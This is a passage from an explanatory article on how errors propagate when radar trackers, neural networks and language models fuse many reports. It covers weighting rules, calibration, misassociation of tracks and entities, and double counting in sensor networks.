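# How errors propagate when AI systems fuse many data sources for decision makers

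## How separate reports are combined into one picture

Data fusion means combining reports from several sources into one estimate of a situation. A report is any single item that a fusion system receives, such as a radar detection, a database record or a news article. A source is whatever first observed or asserted something, and several reports can come from one source. Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research body. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) reproduces that body's definition of data fusion, which covers outputs from "refined position and identity estimates" to assessments of whole "situations and threats".

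Air traffic controllers in the United States use a fused picture to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. Airport radars, long-range radars and the aircraft's own broadcasts all report its position, each with its own error. The aviation regulator, the FAA, defines its fusion display as the combination of all these sources into "a single tracked target". An FAA notice, *N JO 7210.872*, cites more accurate position and velocity, redundancy, and an end to large jumps in a target's displayed position as reasons for fusing. If two radars disagree about where an aircraft is, the software resolves the disagreement before the controller sees the target.

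Other fused pictures draw on far more than radar. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US military. The system combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, and officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Commanders and analysts across the services use it. A fused account that several decision makers share in this way is usually called a common picture.

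### From detection to decision

The steps between a sensor and a decision are easiest to follow in a small system. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2026) simulates cars on a busy highway that share by radio which vehicles they detect. Half of the vehicles share this data, and each of those has five sensors with a range of 200 metres.

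First, each sensor detects the vehicles in its unobstructed view and follows them with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts where an object will be next and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter produces a track, which contains an estimated position and speed, along with a covariance, a matrix that describes the estimated uncertainty in those values. For a single quantity, the covariance is the variance, which is the square of the typical error.

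Then the software has to align the tracks in space and time, since sensors sit in different places and run on different clocks. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a radar measurement taken at 1.000 seconds that arrives at 1.030 seconds. In those 0.03 seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 0.9 metres. If the software uses the arrival time, it will put the car in the wrong place without increasing the stated uncertainty to match. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) describes a similar problem with alignment in space. Cars that share data usually give positions relative to their own satellite fix, so an error in the sender's fix shifts every vehicle in its message by the same amount.

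The next step, association, determines which tracks belong to the same object. In the simulated cars, the software paired the closest tracks first and never put two tracks from one sensor into the same group. When noise pushes two tracks of one vehicle too far apart, the software leaves them separate, and the combined picture shows a ghost, a vehicle that does not exist.

In the simulation, a car with perfect measurements correctly located about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres using only its own sensors, and 98% when it added radio reports. Under heavy sensor noise, radio reports still raised the share from 50% to about 75%. But with this noise, the fused picture also included an average of four nonexistent vehicles for every 50-metre band of distance from the car.

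Once the tracks are in groups, a combining rule turns each group into one estimate. A person or a program then summarises the estimates for a person to read, as a symbol, a map layer or a paragraph in a briefing. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual filing of situation reports with a Maven application. A summary usually omits the covariance and any sign of which reports disagreed.

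The decision comes last, and a person is normally responsible for it. Under the FAA's rules for controllers, in *Chapter 5. Radar*, the fusion equipment "does not relieve the controller of the responsibility to ensure proper identification". A controller can check by calling the pilot, but a military staff may have less opportunity to check. According to officials whom Terrill cites, US forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Many people shared that work, but at that pace they can't have had much time to go back to the original reports.

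### Two rules for combining

For measurements of a quantity, such as a position or a temperature, the standard rule is inverse-variance weighting. Each measurement counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. For two measurements $z_1$ and $z_2$ with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{z_1/\sigma_1^2+z_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}$$

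Averaging two measurements that each have variance 1 gives a variance of 0.5, and averaging ten gives 0.1. If one sensor has variance 1 and the other 4, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the fused variance is 0.8, so even the less precise sensor helps a little. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the fused variance is always below the smaller of the two input variances.

The formula for the fused variance does not include the readings themselves, $z_1$ and $z_2$, so disagreement between them does not increase it. Two readings of 100 metres, each with variance 1, fuse to 100 metres with variance 0.5. Readings of 100 and 110 metres, again each with variance 1, fuse to 105 metres with the same variance of 0.5, although at least one of them must be badly wrong. Engineers therefore add separate checks for disagreement.

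Independence comes in through a missing term. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the actual variance of a weighted average is

$$w_1^2\sigma_1^2+w_2^2\sigma_2^2+2w_1w_2c$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the two errors. Inverse-variance weighting sets $c$ to zero. For two measurements of variance 1 the actual value is $0.5+0.5c$. If both sensors always make the same error, $c$ is 1 and averaging gains nothing: the variance stays at 1 while the rule states 0.5.

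Yes-or-no questions need a different rule, and it works on odds. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule starts from the odds before any report (the prior) and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each report: how probable the report is if the answer is yes, divided by how probable it is if the answer is no. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\text{log-odds after}=\text{log-odds before}+\log\frac{P(r_1\mid \text{yes})}{P(r_1\mid \text{no})}+\log\frac{P(r_2\mid \text{yes})}{P(r_2\mid \text{no})}$$

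Suppose an emergency manager needs to know whether a bridge is passable and starts from an even prior. Two observers both say yes, and each is right 80% of the time, whether or not the bridge is passable. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Together they give odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. A third matching report from an equally reliable observer would raise it to 0.985. The result also depends a good deal on the prior. If the manager had started with a probability of only 1 in 100, the same two reports would raise it to 0.14.

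Analysts often report probabilities that already include the prior, so adding the log-odds of two such reports counts the prior twice, as *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) warns. If the prior is 10% and two analysts each hold separate evidence that favors the claim 4 to 1, each reports 0.31. The correct combined probability is 0.64, but adding their reported log-odds gives a probability of 0.16, lower than either analyst's own figure. Subtracting one copy of the prior log-odds from the sum corrects the error. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that this corrected rule is exact when the analysts share a prior and their evidence is independent given the truth. Plain averaging is exact when the probabilities describe alternative cases instead of separate evidence about one case.

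This rule assumes independence when it gives each report its own likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if, once the truth is fixed, knowing that one observer erred makes an error by the other no more likely. Good observers' reports should agree often, but their mistakes must be unrelated. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) applies odds multiplication to graded intelligence reports and finds that it behaves very well when two reports agree. The independence assumption also matters most when reports agree, because a second report copied from the first will always agree with it. With such a copy, the probability that the bridge is passable is still 0.80, but the formula gives 0.94.

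### Consistent and calibrated

Engineers call an estimate consistent, or conservative, when its stated uncertainty is at least as large as its actual error warrants. (Statisticians use "consistent" for an estimate that approaches the truth as data accumulate.) For a single quantity, the stated variance must be no smaller than the average squared error. For several quantities, *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing* (2010) requires that the stated covariance minus the actual one have no negative eigenvalues, which means the estimate is not overconfident in any direction.

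Two consistent inputs can produce an inconsistent output. In the example of the sensors that always err together, the reported variance of 1 is correct for each sensor, but the fused estimate still has a reported variance of 0.5. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) therefore requires a fusion rule to turn conservative inputs into a conservative result for every joint covariance the designer considers possible.

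Consistency is a one-sided demand. An estimate that places an aircraft somewhere over Europe, with a variance to match, is perfectly consistent and of no use to a controller. Calibration, the corresponding idea for stated probabilities, cuts both ways: among all claims given 80%, about 80% should turn out true, no more and no fewer. Two numbers are in common use for checking probabilities:

- Expected calibration error: sort the claims into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share that proved right in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each.
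- Brier score: the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was not; lower is better.

If a system assigns a probability of 0.94 to its answers on questions like whether the bridge is passable, and is right 80% of the time, its expected calibration error is 0.14 and its Brier score is 0.18. Assigning 0.80 instead would lower these to 0 and 0.16. The number of correct answers would be the same in both cases, because both probabilities lead to the answer "passable". *Every pooling rule has its world* makes the general point that several rules that produce quite different probabilities give the same verdicts at a threshold of one half.

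Decision makers often use other thresholds. Suppose that sending a relief convoy over the bridge gains 1 unit if the bridge holds and loses 9 if it doesn't, while waiting gains and loses nothing. Crossing then makes sense only if the probability that the bridge will hold is above 0.9. The manager sends the convoy because the stated probability is 0.94, which gives an expected gain of 0.4. If the real probability is 0.80, the expected result is a loss of 1. A manager who had seen the 0.80 would have held the convoy back and sent someone to inspect the bridge. A confident error is worse than an uncertain one mainly because an uncertain estimate prompts a check that might correct it.

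An overconfident estimate is also harder to correct inside the software. Suppose a tracker's estimate is 3 metres off but its stated variance is only 0.1, and a good new measurement with a variance of 1 arrives. Inverse-variance weighting gives the new measurement a weight of only 9%, so most of the error survives. If the tracker's stated variance were 9, the weight would be 90%. Over many updates, the estimate can drift away from the object while its stated variance keeps shrinking. *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion*, a 2014 paper on fusing estimates whose correlation is unknown, likewise says that consistency is desirable because inconsistent estimators may diverge.

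### When a neural network or a language model does the combining

In the methods described so far, association and weighting are explicit steps that an engineer can inspect. Neural networks instead perform them as part of a larger computation. A common design, which Gammelli and colleagues describe, projects features from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar onto one map-like grid of the scene seen from above. Features that land in the same cell contribute to the same description, so association depends largely on the geometry of the grid, and weights learned in training determine how much each sensor counts. The output is typically a set of objects with confidence scores. Designers can also train a network to output a covariance, which the textbook recommends, though it cautions that the confidence estimates of neural modules are often miscalibrated.

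An aggregator model is a language model that reads several reports and gives one answer, probability or summary. It must determine whether "the convoy" in one report and "six trucks" in another are the same vehicles, and how reliable each report is. The output may not show either judgement, and a paragraph of prose has no obvious place for a variance.

One response is to have the language model judge each fact separately and combine the judgments with an explicit formula. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tried this with the odds rule. Multiplying roughly 25 likelihood ratios drove 96% of the cases to a probability of exactly 0.000, even though the prior was high. The scores also ranked cases poorly. The chance that a true case scored above a false one fell to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing, while a plain average of the scores for the individual facts reached 0.83. Twenty-five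 ratios of 0.4, each mild evidence against, multiply to about one in nine billion, but 25 facts about one case are very unlikely to hold that much independent evidence.

An explicit formula for combining reports is only as good as its assumptions. Graf (2026) writes in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that independence of error sources "fails routinely" when several agents observe a shared world. Three mechanisms account for most cases in which a fused picture is wrong but its stated confidence is high. Misassociation attaches a report to the wrong object, person, place or event, and the combining rule then produces a more precise estimate from evidence about something else. Double counting, which engineers also call data incest, treats reports that repeat the same evidence as independent. Correlated errors tend to occur together and in the same direction across different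 sources, so even sources that never exchanged information can agree on something false.

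## Reports attached to the wrong object, person or place

Both combining rules assume that each measurement has already been matched to the right object. This matching, called association, is usually the difficult part, according to *Data association*, a tutorial for the open-source tracking library Stone Soup.

### How a tracker matches measurements to objects

A plain radar return carries no name, so the tracker has to go by position. Its Kalman filter predicts where the next measurement should fall, $\hat z$, and also computes a covariance $S$ for the gap between that prediction and a real measurement, which adds the uncertainty of the prediction to that of the sensor. For each new measurement $z$ it then works out a covariance-weighted distance:

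$$D(z)=(z-\hat z)^{\top}S^{-1}(z-\hat z)$$

For a single quantity, $D$ is the squared gap divided by the variance. The weighting matters because most sensors are less accurate in one direction than in another. Suppose a radar measures distance to within 10 metres and direction to within a thousandth of a radian. At a range of 140 kilometres, its sideways error is about 140 metres. If we ignore the prediction's uncertainty, a return 30 metres too far out has a $D$ of 9, while a return 140 metres to the side has a $D$ of 1 and is the better match.

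The tracker next throws out every measurement whose $D$ exceeds a limit. Engineers call the region inside the limit the gate. If each measurement has one quantity, a limit of 6.6 keeps 99% of the correct measurements. If it has two, keeping 99% takes a limit of 9.2. A wider gate loses fewer correct measurements but lets in more wrong ones.

Several measurements often remain because of other nearby objects or clutter (returns from waves, birds or rain). The simplest rule is to take the one with the smallest $D$, the nearest neighbour. *Tracking in Clutter With Nearest Neighbor Filters* (Li and Bar-Shalom, 1996) describes this as one of the most widely used methods for tracking in clutter. But if each track is matched separately, two tracks can end up with the same measurement. Suppose two tracks predict positions of 0 and 10 metres, and measurements arrive at 7 and 18. The measurement at 7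 is nearest to both. Global assignment avoids this by comparing complete pairings and picking the one with the smallest total distance. Pairing 0 with 7 and 10 with 18 gives squared distances that add up to 113, and the reverse pairing gives 333, so global assignment picks the first.

### How often the match is wrong

The smallest case that can go wrong has two objects on a line, a distance $d$ apart. The tracker knows both positions exactly and receives one measurement of each, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Writing out the squared distances shows that the best pairing simply keeps the measurements in order: the left one goes to the left object. It is wrong whenever noise has reversed the order. The difference between the two measurements has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$, so

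$$P(\text{swap})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a track instead takes its own nearest neighbour, it picks the wrong measurement with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the swap probability above.

| Distance between objects | Best joint pairing is wrong | Nearest neighbour is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $1\sigma$ | 24% | 36% |
| $2\sigma$ | 8% | 14% |
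| $3\sigma$ | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| $4\sigma$ | 0.2% | 0.5% |

No cleverer rule can beat the middle column if positions are all there is to go on.

*Misassociation Probability in M2TA and T2TA* (Areta, Bar-Shalom and Rothrock, 2007) calculates the same probabilities for radar tracking in three dimensions and checks them against 1,000 simulated runs. For two targets about one standard deviation apart, nearest neighbour was wrong 40% of the time and global assignment 23.5%. At three standard deviations, the error rates were 6.5% and 1.6%. The rates for global assignment agree with the one-dimensional formula because only errors along the line between the targets affect it. Nearest neighbour does worse in three dimensions because noise in the other two directions can also make the correct measurement farther away than the wrong one.

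Two targets are easiest to confuse when the tracker's estimates of both are equally precise. In one of their results, for targets very close together, the tracker assigned the second target's measurement to the first track 49% of the time when it had 30 earlier measurements of the second target, but only 32% of the time when it had 5. This happens because the predicted measurements of a poorly known target scatter over a wide area, and many of them land well outside the tight region around the first track.

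Mori, Chang and colleagues dealt with crowds of objects in *Tracking Performance Evaluation*, a 1988 report for a US missile-defence project. They found that a track receives the correct measurement with a probability of about

$$P_C\approx e^{-\pi\rho\sigma^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of objects per unit of area in the sensor's image and $\sigma$ is the combined error of prediction and measurement. Since $\pi\sigma^2$ is the area of a circle of radius $\sigma$, the exponent is the expected number of other objects inside that circle. With 0.1 other objects, 90% of matches are right, and with 0.4, 67% are. Halving the error cuts the exponent to a quarter, so a sensor twice as good takes the second case back to the first. In simulations with 100 objects the formula held up well down to about 50% correct, and below that the assignment did somewhat better than the formula. Most of the mistakes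 were simple swaps between two objects.

False alarms count twice in the exponent, so the density $\rho$ becomes $\rho+2\rho_{FA}$, where $\rho_{FA}$ is the density of false alarms. Global assignment chooses a wrong match with a real neighbour only if it improves the total over two tracks. A false alarm belongs to no other track, so it only has to lie closer than the correct measurement.

These probabilities are for a single update, and a track goes through many. If each update has an independent 2% chance of a swap, a track has only a 55% chance of getting through 30 updates without one. An average can also hide where errors are most likely. In the table, the best pairing is wrong about a hundred times as often at one $\sigma$ as at four. *When the Closest Targets Make the Difference* (Marano, Braca and colleagues, 2022) analyses association errors between two observers.

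Swapping two close objects can do harm even though neither symbol on the map moves far, because the swap completely exchanges the identity, history and perhaps intelligence assessment attached to each track. Mori and colleagues judged tracking performance by the share of correct measurements in each track because a missile defence has to tell warheads from decoys by watching each object over time, and a track that mixes two objects is useless for that. A track can also get the wrong identity without any swap of positions, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes connected a military aircraft's signal with an Iranian airliner in 1988.

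### Why the stated uncertainty misses the error

Once it has chosen a measurement, a nearest-neighbour filter updates its variance with the ordinary Kalman formula. For a single quantity this is

$$P_{\text{new}}=P-\frac{P^2}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ that of the measurement. The formula has no term for the chance that the measurement came from something else. A prediction with variance 6 and a measurement with variance 4 give a new variance of 2.4, whether the match is right or wrong.

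Li and Bar-Shalom derived both the variance that such a filter will calculate on average after an update and the actual mean squared error. In the case they give as typical, the sensor detects the object 70% of the time, the gate is 99%, and an average of 0.3 false returns fall inside the one-standard-deviation ellipse. With those values, their formulas imply that the nearest measurement is false in 54% of updates. If the prediction has variance 6 in each of two directions and the measurement has variance 4, the calculated variance after the update averages 2.5, but the actual mean squared error is 7.0. The update therefore makes the estimate a little worse than the prediction, while the calculated variance falls by more than half. Li and Bar-Shalom note that the two figures usually differ greatly, most of all while a filter is losing its target.

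The overconfidence then makes the next match worse, because $S$ includes the track's stated variance. The earlier tracker was 3 metres off with a stated variance of 0.1, so the correct measurement, with variance 1, has a $D$ of $9/1.1$, or 8.2. This is above the gate's 99% limit of 6.6, and the tracker discards the measurement as belonging to something else. It will accept a false return near its own wrong position, and the track can then follow clutter indefinitely.

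### Three ways to allow for a wrong match

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975), in *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association*, proposed a tracker that uses every measurement in the gate instead of choosing one. It computes the probability that each measurement is the right one, and the probability that none is. It then averages the estimates that the measurements would lead to, weighted by these probabilities, and adds a term to the variance that grows with the spread of the estimates.

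With two candidates the extra term is simple. Say the first would give an estimate $a$ with probability $\beta$, the second would give $b$ with probability $1-\beta$, and either way the variance would be $\sigma_0^2$. The average is $\beta a+(1-\beta)b$, and the variance around it is

$$\sigma^2=\sigma_0^2+\beta(1-\beta)(a-b)^2$$

If the candidates lead to positions of 98 and 106 metres, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and each with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 100.4 metres and its variance is $4+0.21\times64$, or 17.4. Unlike the variance from inverse-variance weighting, this one depends on the readings, so it rises when the candidates disagree. The extra term disappears when one candidate has a probability of 1. In *The probabilistic data association filter*, Bar-Shalom, Daum and Huang (2009) call weighting the candidates by probability a soft decision, and committing to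 the single best match a hard one.

When several objects are close together, the probabilities depend on one another, because a measurement that belongs to one object can't also belong to its neighbour. The joint version of the method therefore considers complete pairings of measurements with objects. Suppose two objects are at 0 and 2, and measurements with a standard deviation of 1 arrive at 0.5 and 1.0. The pairing that keeps them in order is 2.7 times as likely as the crossed one, so its probability is 73%. Global assignment would choose that pairing and discard the 27% chance that the crossed one is right. The joint method updates each object using both measurements, with a weight of 73% on its measurement in the ordered pairing and 27% on the other.

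Probabilistic association can require a lot of computation. With equal numbers of objects and measurements, and no missed detections, $N$ objects allow $N!$ pairings, which is 24 for four objects and 3.6 million for ten. Baum, Willett and colleagues, in *Approximate Calculation of Marginal Association Probabilities using a Hybrid Data Association Model*, simulated 16 closely spaced targets, which allow about 21 trillion. To make the problem manageable, they relaxed the rule that each object gives exactly one measurement. Relaxing it for every object except the one being matched makes the calculation very fast. Keeping the rule for one more object at a time took somewhat longer but gave smaller errors over 30 runs, though they warn that the ranking may differ in other scenarios. Ordinary video tracking needs only modest computation. *PKF* (2024) uses probabilistic association to follow objects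 in video on a single laptop processor, provided another program has already detected them.

Averaging can also merge tracks. If two aircraft fly side by side 40 metres apart and both pairings are equally likely, each track moves to the midpoint, and the screen shows two aircraft in one place. The added variance, $0.25\times40^2$ or 400, correctly reflects an uncertainty of 20 metres, but a controller who sees only the symbols gets a false picture. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (2023) analyses this merging and the opposite error, repulsion, which affects methods that commit to one pairing. Suppose two objects on a line are one $\sigma$ apart. If the tracker always assigns the left measurement to the left object, the measured gap between them averages 1.4 $\sigma$. When noise reverses the order of the measurements, the tracker assigns each to the wrong object, so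 the left object still appears on the left and the tracks are pushed apart.

Multiple hypothesis tracking delays the decision about which measurement belongs to which object. The tracker keeps several hypotheses, each a complete set of assignments, and rescores them by how well each predicted the new measurements as they arrive. Suppose two trucks meet at a crossroads, and the data slightly favour the hypothesis that each went straight on (55%) over the hypothesis that each turned off (45%). If the next measurements are four times as likely under the second hypothesis, its probability rises to 77%. A tracker that kept only the likelier hypothesis at the crossroads would have discarded the second one. The method is now standard, and the *Journal of Advances in Information Fusion* published a special issue on it in 2019, which opened with a review of the method's first forty years.

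This method can produce too many accounts to keep. Two possible pairings in each of 20 scans make about a million, so the software has to delete unlikely ones as it goes, and it sometimes deletes the true one. The method also works best when it can wait for more data, which a commander may not be able to do. In practice, the display usually shows only the leading account, so the common picture omits the uncertainty recorded in the computer's memory.

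The least ambitious remedy is covariance compensation, in which the tracker still makes a hard choice but enlarges the stated covariance to allow for the chance that the choice was wrong. Drummond (2008) notes in *Track covariance compensation for data misassociations* that a computed covariance may not realistically indicate the track's inaccuracy, and extends the correction to several association algorithms. In the example with candidates at 98 and 106 metres, an adequate correction has to add $(1-\beta)(a-b)^2$, because the tracker has put the object at $a$ and will be off by the full distance if $b$ was right.

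| Method | Position in metres | Stated variance | Actual mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 98 | 4 | 23.2 |
| Nearest neighbour, compensated | 98 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Probabilistic association | 100.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Multiple hypotheses | 98 (70%) or 106 (30%) | 4 for each | 23.2 if only the first is shown |

Compensation does not correct the position, but it stops the overconfidence from causing errors in later matches and misleading whoever reads the track. It also fits into existing trackers. All three remedies depend on $\beta$, the probability that a match is right, which the tracker computes from its covariances and an assumed density of false returns. If those are too optimistic, $\beta$ will be too close to 1 and the correction will nearly vanish.

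### When two sensors disagree about the scene

Matching gets harder when each sensor produces its own tracks and a fusion centre has to decide which belong together. If the sensors differ in resolution, one may show two close aircraft separately while the other shows a single blob between them. Suppose the aircraft are 100 metres apart, the blob lies halfway between them, and every position has a stated standard deviation of 20 metres. The distance $D$ between the blob and either aircraft is $50^2/800$, or 3.1, so the match passes the gate easily. Fusing the blob with one of the aircraft lowers that aircraft's stated standard deviation to 14 metres, but also moves its position 25 metres towards the middle, a bias that the better sensor alone would not have had.

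*Fusion of sensors with dissimilar measurement/tracking accuracies* (1993) found that when one sensor resolves a cluster of targets and the other does not, the fused track performs worse than the worst sensor under certain conditions. The textbook result that even an imprecise sensor helps a little holds only if both sensors are measuring the same object. The paper proposed changing the association algorithm rather than the formula for combining the data. When targets are very close together, a sensor's failure to separate them is often more likely than a wrong match. If a tracker doesn't allow for this, one of its tracks may drift away by following false returns. Mori and colleagues therefore counted a merged measurement as bad, just like a measurement from the wrong object.

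The other problem is misalignment, where an error in a sensor's assumed position or direction shifts everything it reports. This happens, for example, when a car shares data based on an inaccurate satellite fix. Averaging over time does not remove the shift, and the stated covariance normally doesn't include it.

Suppose two sensors measure position along a line, each with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and one has a constant offset of 100 metres. A 99% gate on the difference between their tracks extends to 73 metres. The two tracks of a single aircraft will fall within it only about 17% of the time, and the other 83% of the time the picture will show two aircraft. Now suppose three aircraft are in a row at 0, 100 and 200 metres. The misaligned sensor places them at 100, 200 and 300 metres, so its first aircraft lands exactly on the other sensor's second, and its second on the other sensor's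 third. The software merges both pairs with a $D$ close to zero, which looks like excellent agreement, and leaves one unmatched track at each end. The picture then shows four aircraft, two of which are each a blend of two different aircraft.

Widening the gate brings the duplicates together but merges more neighbours. *Improvement in Track to Track Association from Using an Adaptive Threshold* (2019) studies how to set the gate according to the situation, and reviews two other approaches. The first adds features such as target type, which always improved association in the work it cites. The second estimates the offset and the pairing together, because the software needs correct pairs to measure the offset and needs the offset to find the correct pairs. In the row of three aircraft, a shift of zero with one aircraft missing from each sensor's view fits two pairs perfectly, and a shift of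 100 metres fits all three, so only the third aircraft distinguishes the two explanations. If a sensor really had missed one aircraft, the same calculation could give the wrong answer.

### Namesakes and aliases in text

In text, the system matches names to known entities in a database (people, organisations, places, works) instead of matching radar returns to tracks. A search for similar names replaces the gate, and the system uses the words around the name to measure distance. As with radar, two errors are possible. A false merge puts two entities under one record, and a false split gives one entity two records, like the duplicate aircraft from a misaligned sensor.

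As in the formula for crowds of objects, the chance of a correct match depends mostly on how many other candidates fit the report equally well. Suppose 40 people in a register share a name, and a report mentions one of them and gives a profession that one person in ten has. On average, about four others will also fit, and a clerk who picks one of the matching records will be right about a quarter of the time. If the report also gives a year of birth that one person in 60 shares, the clerk will be right 97% of the time. Summaries tend to drop such details, even though a single one can be enough to identify the person.

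Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, measured both kinds of error in GPTKB 2.0. They built this database of 1.6 million entities and 38.4 million facts by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about one entity after another. Whenever a fact mentions an entity, the software retrieves the five known entities with the most similar names. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, receives the fact and a short description of each candidate, then picks one of them, "none of the above" or "unsure".

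If the answer is "none of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity, and GPT-5-mini compares it with existing entities that have exactly the same name. This second round is needed because more entities can share a name than fit on the list. The database contains 309 entities called Faculty of Law, one per university, and the right one may not be among the first five. In tracking terms, the correct object would be outside the gate. When Hu and colleagues left out the second round, the system assigned 5 of 100 new entities to an existing record. Of 100 mentions that did belong to an existing entity, 22 referred to one that already had duplicate records.

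For the full system they checked four samples of 100 decisions by hand:

- Where the software had merged a mention with an entity of the same name, 2 merges were wrong.
- Where it had merged different names, 9 were wrong.
- Where it had kept two entities of the same name apart, it was right every time.
- For 5 of 100 entities, a duplicate existed under a similar name.

The samples are small, so the 9% could easily be anything from 4% to 16%. The last figure is probably an underestimate, since the search would miss a duplicate with a very different name. The ordering is still informative, because the model was good at telling namesakes apart and weaker at recognising when two names mean the same thing, where it tended to merge things that were only related. For instance, it merged GSettings, a programming interface for storing preferences on Linux, with dconf, the system that usually stores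 them.

These results are much better than matching by name alone. A version of the database that used names as identifiers listed 365 members of the eurozone, while GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 and the real number was 21. But the results are worse than GPT-5-mini's score when the matching step was tested separately. It was 99% accurate on 100 prepared questions, half of which called for a merge and half for a new entity. The live system draws on a growing database that already contains earlier mistakes, and it handles a different mix of cases, so testing the matching step alone can make the finished product look safer than it is.

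One of the two false merges of namesakes involved Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a sixteenth-century duke of Urbino. The software attached her to the record of another Eleonora Gonzaga, who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. An error like this is hard to catch by checking facts one by one, because each fact in the merged record is true of someone with that name, and a reader who searches for the name will find support for it. A second paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that the share of facts an automatic checker rated true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% when it had no description of their subject. Some of the facts could no longer be verified because the name alone didn't identify who or what they were about.

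Events are harder to tell apart than people because they often have no name. Suppose one news report gives 12 dead in an explosion in a city and another, from the same day, gives 15. If there was one explosion, a summary that treats the reports as two events will give 27 dead and suggest a coordinated attack. If there were two explosions, a summary that merges the reports will give a toll of 12 to 15, apparently confirmed by two sources. Hu and colleagues tested single facts, each with its own context, so their error rates don't apply to a model that has to sort dozens of overlapping reports while writing a paragraph. A proper test would use sets of reports about similar but separate events, with the true grouping known in advance, and score the grouping as well as the individual sentences.

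### Which systems keep the doubt

Some text systems are designed to always pick one match for a name. The method in *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (Pons, Bilalli and Queralt, 2025) starts with ten candidates and has a language model narrow them down by category. If a text about the MTV awards mentions "Justin", the model chooses "musician" over "politician", and the software removes Justin Trudeau. If the model answers that no category fits, the software asks again with fuller descriptions, but the procedure always ends with exactly one name. ChatEL, an earlier method used for comparison in the paper, sometimes gives no answer when the context is too thin. The paper used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A better model would make fewer mistakes with this procedure, but nothing in the output would mark the remaining ones as uncertain.

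GPTKB 2.0 lets the model answer "unsure" and leave a mention unattached, but only in the first round, and no decision carries a probability. To save money, the software stops asking the model about a name once that name has appeared in the same kind of fact more than 50 times and has always been linked to the same entity. Hu and colleagues found no errors in 100 of these automatic links, but a mistake made consistently enough would become permanent. The system logs the candidates, the context and the exact question behind each decision, and anyone can open them on the website. This helps users who already suspect a mistake, but other readers see only one record with one name on it.

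The website also links names in text that a user types in, and the evidence it displays includes how often each name has had each meaning in the database. "Mercury" has meant the planet 53 times and the Roman god 16 times, so without context the odds favor the planet by about 3.3 to 1. In one example, the software still correctly chose the god because of the surrounding words. The user can see both counts but again receives a single answer, with no figure for how close the decision was.

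Tracking methods show that such a figure is worth passing on, and the odds rule can use one too. The emergency manager's two observers at the bridge are each right 80% of the time. Suppose each report also has an independent 30% chance of being about a different bridge, and half of all reports on other bridges are "passable". Then a "passable" report has a probability of $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.5$, or 0.71, if this bridge is passable, and 0.29 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 2.4, and two such reports raise an even prior to 0.86 instead of 0.94. The convoy needed more than 0.9, so a manager who knows that the bridge's name is in doubt sends someone to look first.

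## Double counting in sensor networks

Two tracks of the same aircraft may not be separate evidence about it. If both rest on the same radar return, the combining rule counts that return twice, and the stated variance falls as if a second radar had confirmed the first. This error, a form of data incest, can occur in any network where a measurement can reach the same computer more than once, even if every sensor works and the tracks are matched correctly.

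### How evidence comes back

Relays are a common cause of double counting. *Treatment of Dependent Information in Multisensor Kalman Filtering and Data Fusion*, by Noack, Sijs and colleagues, gives an example in which node A sends its measurement to nodes B and C. To save bandwidth, B and C each combine it with a measurement of their own and forward only the result to node D. Neither message shows that A's measurement is in both.

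Suppose all three measurements have variance 1. B and C then each send an estimate with variance 0.5, which is correct. D averages the two estimates and states a variance of 0.25, which would be right for four independent measurements. But there were only three, and A's has half the total weight, so the actual variance is $0.5^2+0.25^2+0.25^2$, or 0.375. An equal average of the three would have a variance of 0.333. Double counting makes the estimate slightly worse here and its stated uncertainty much too small.

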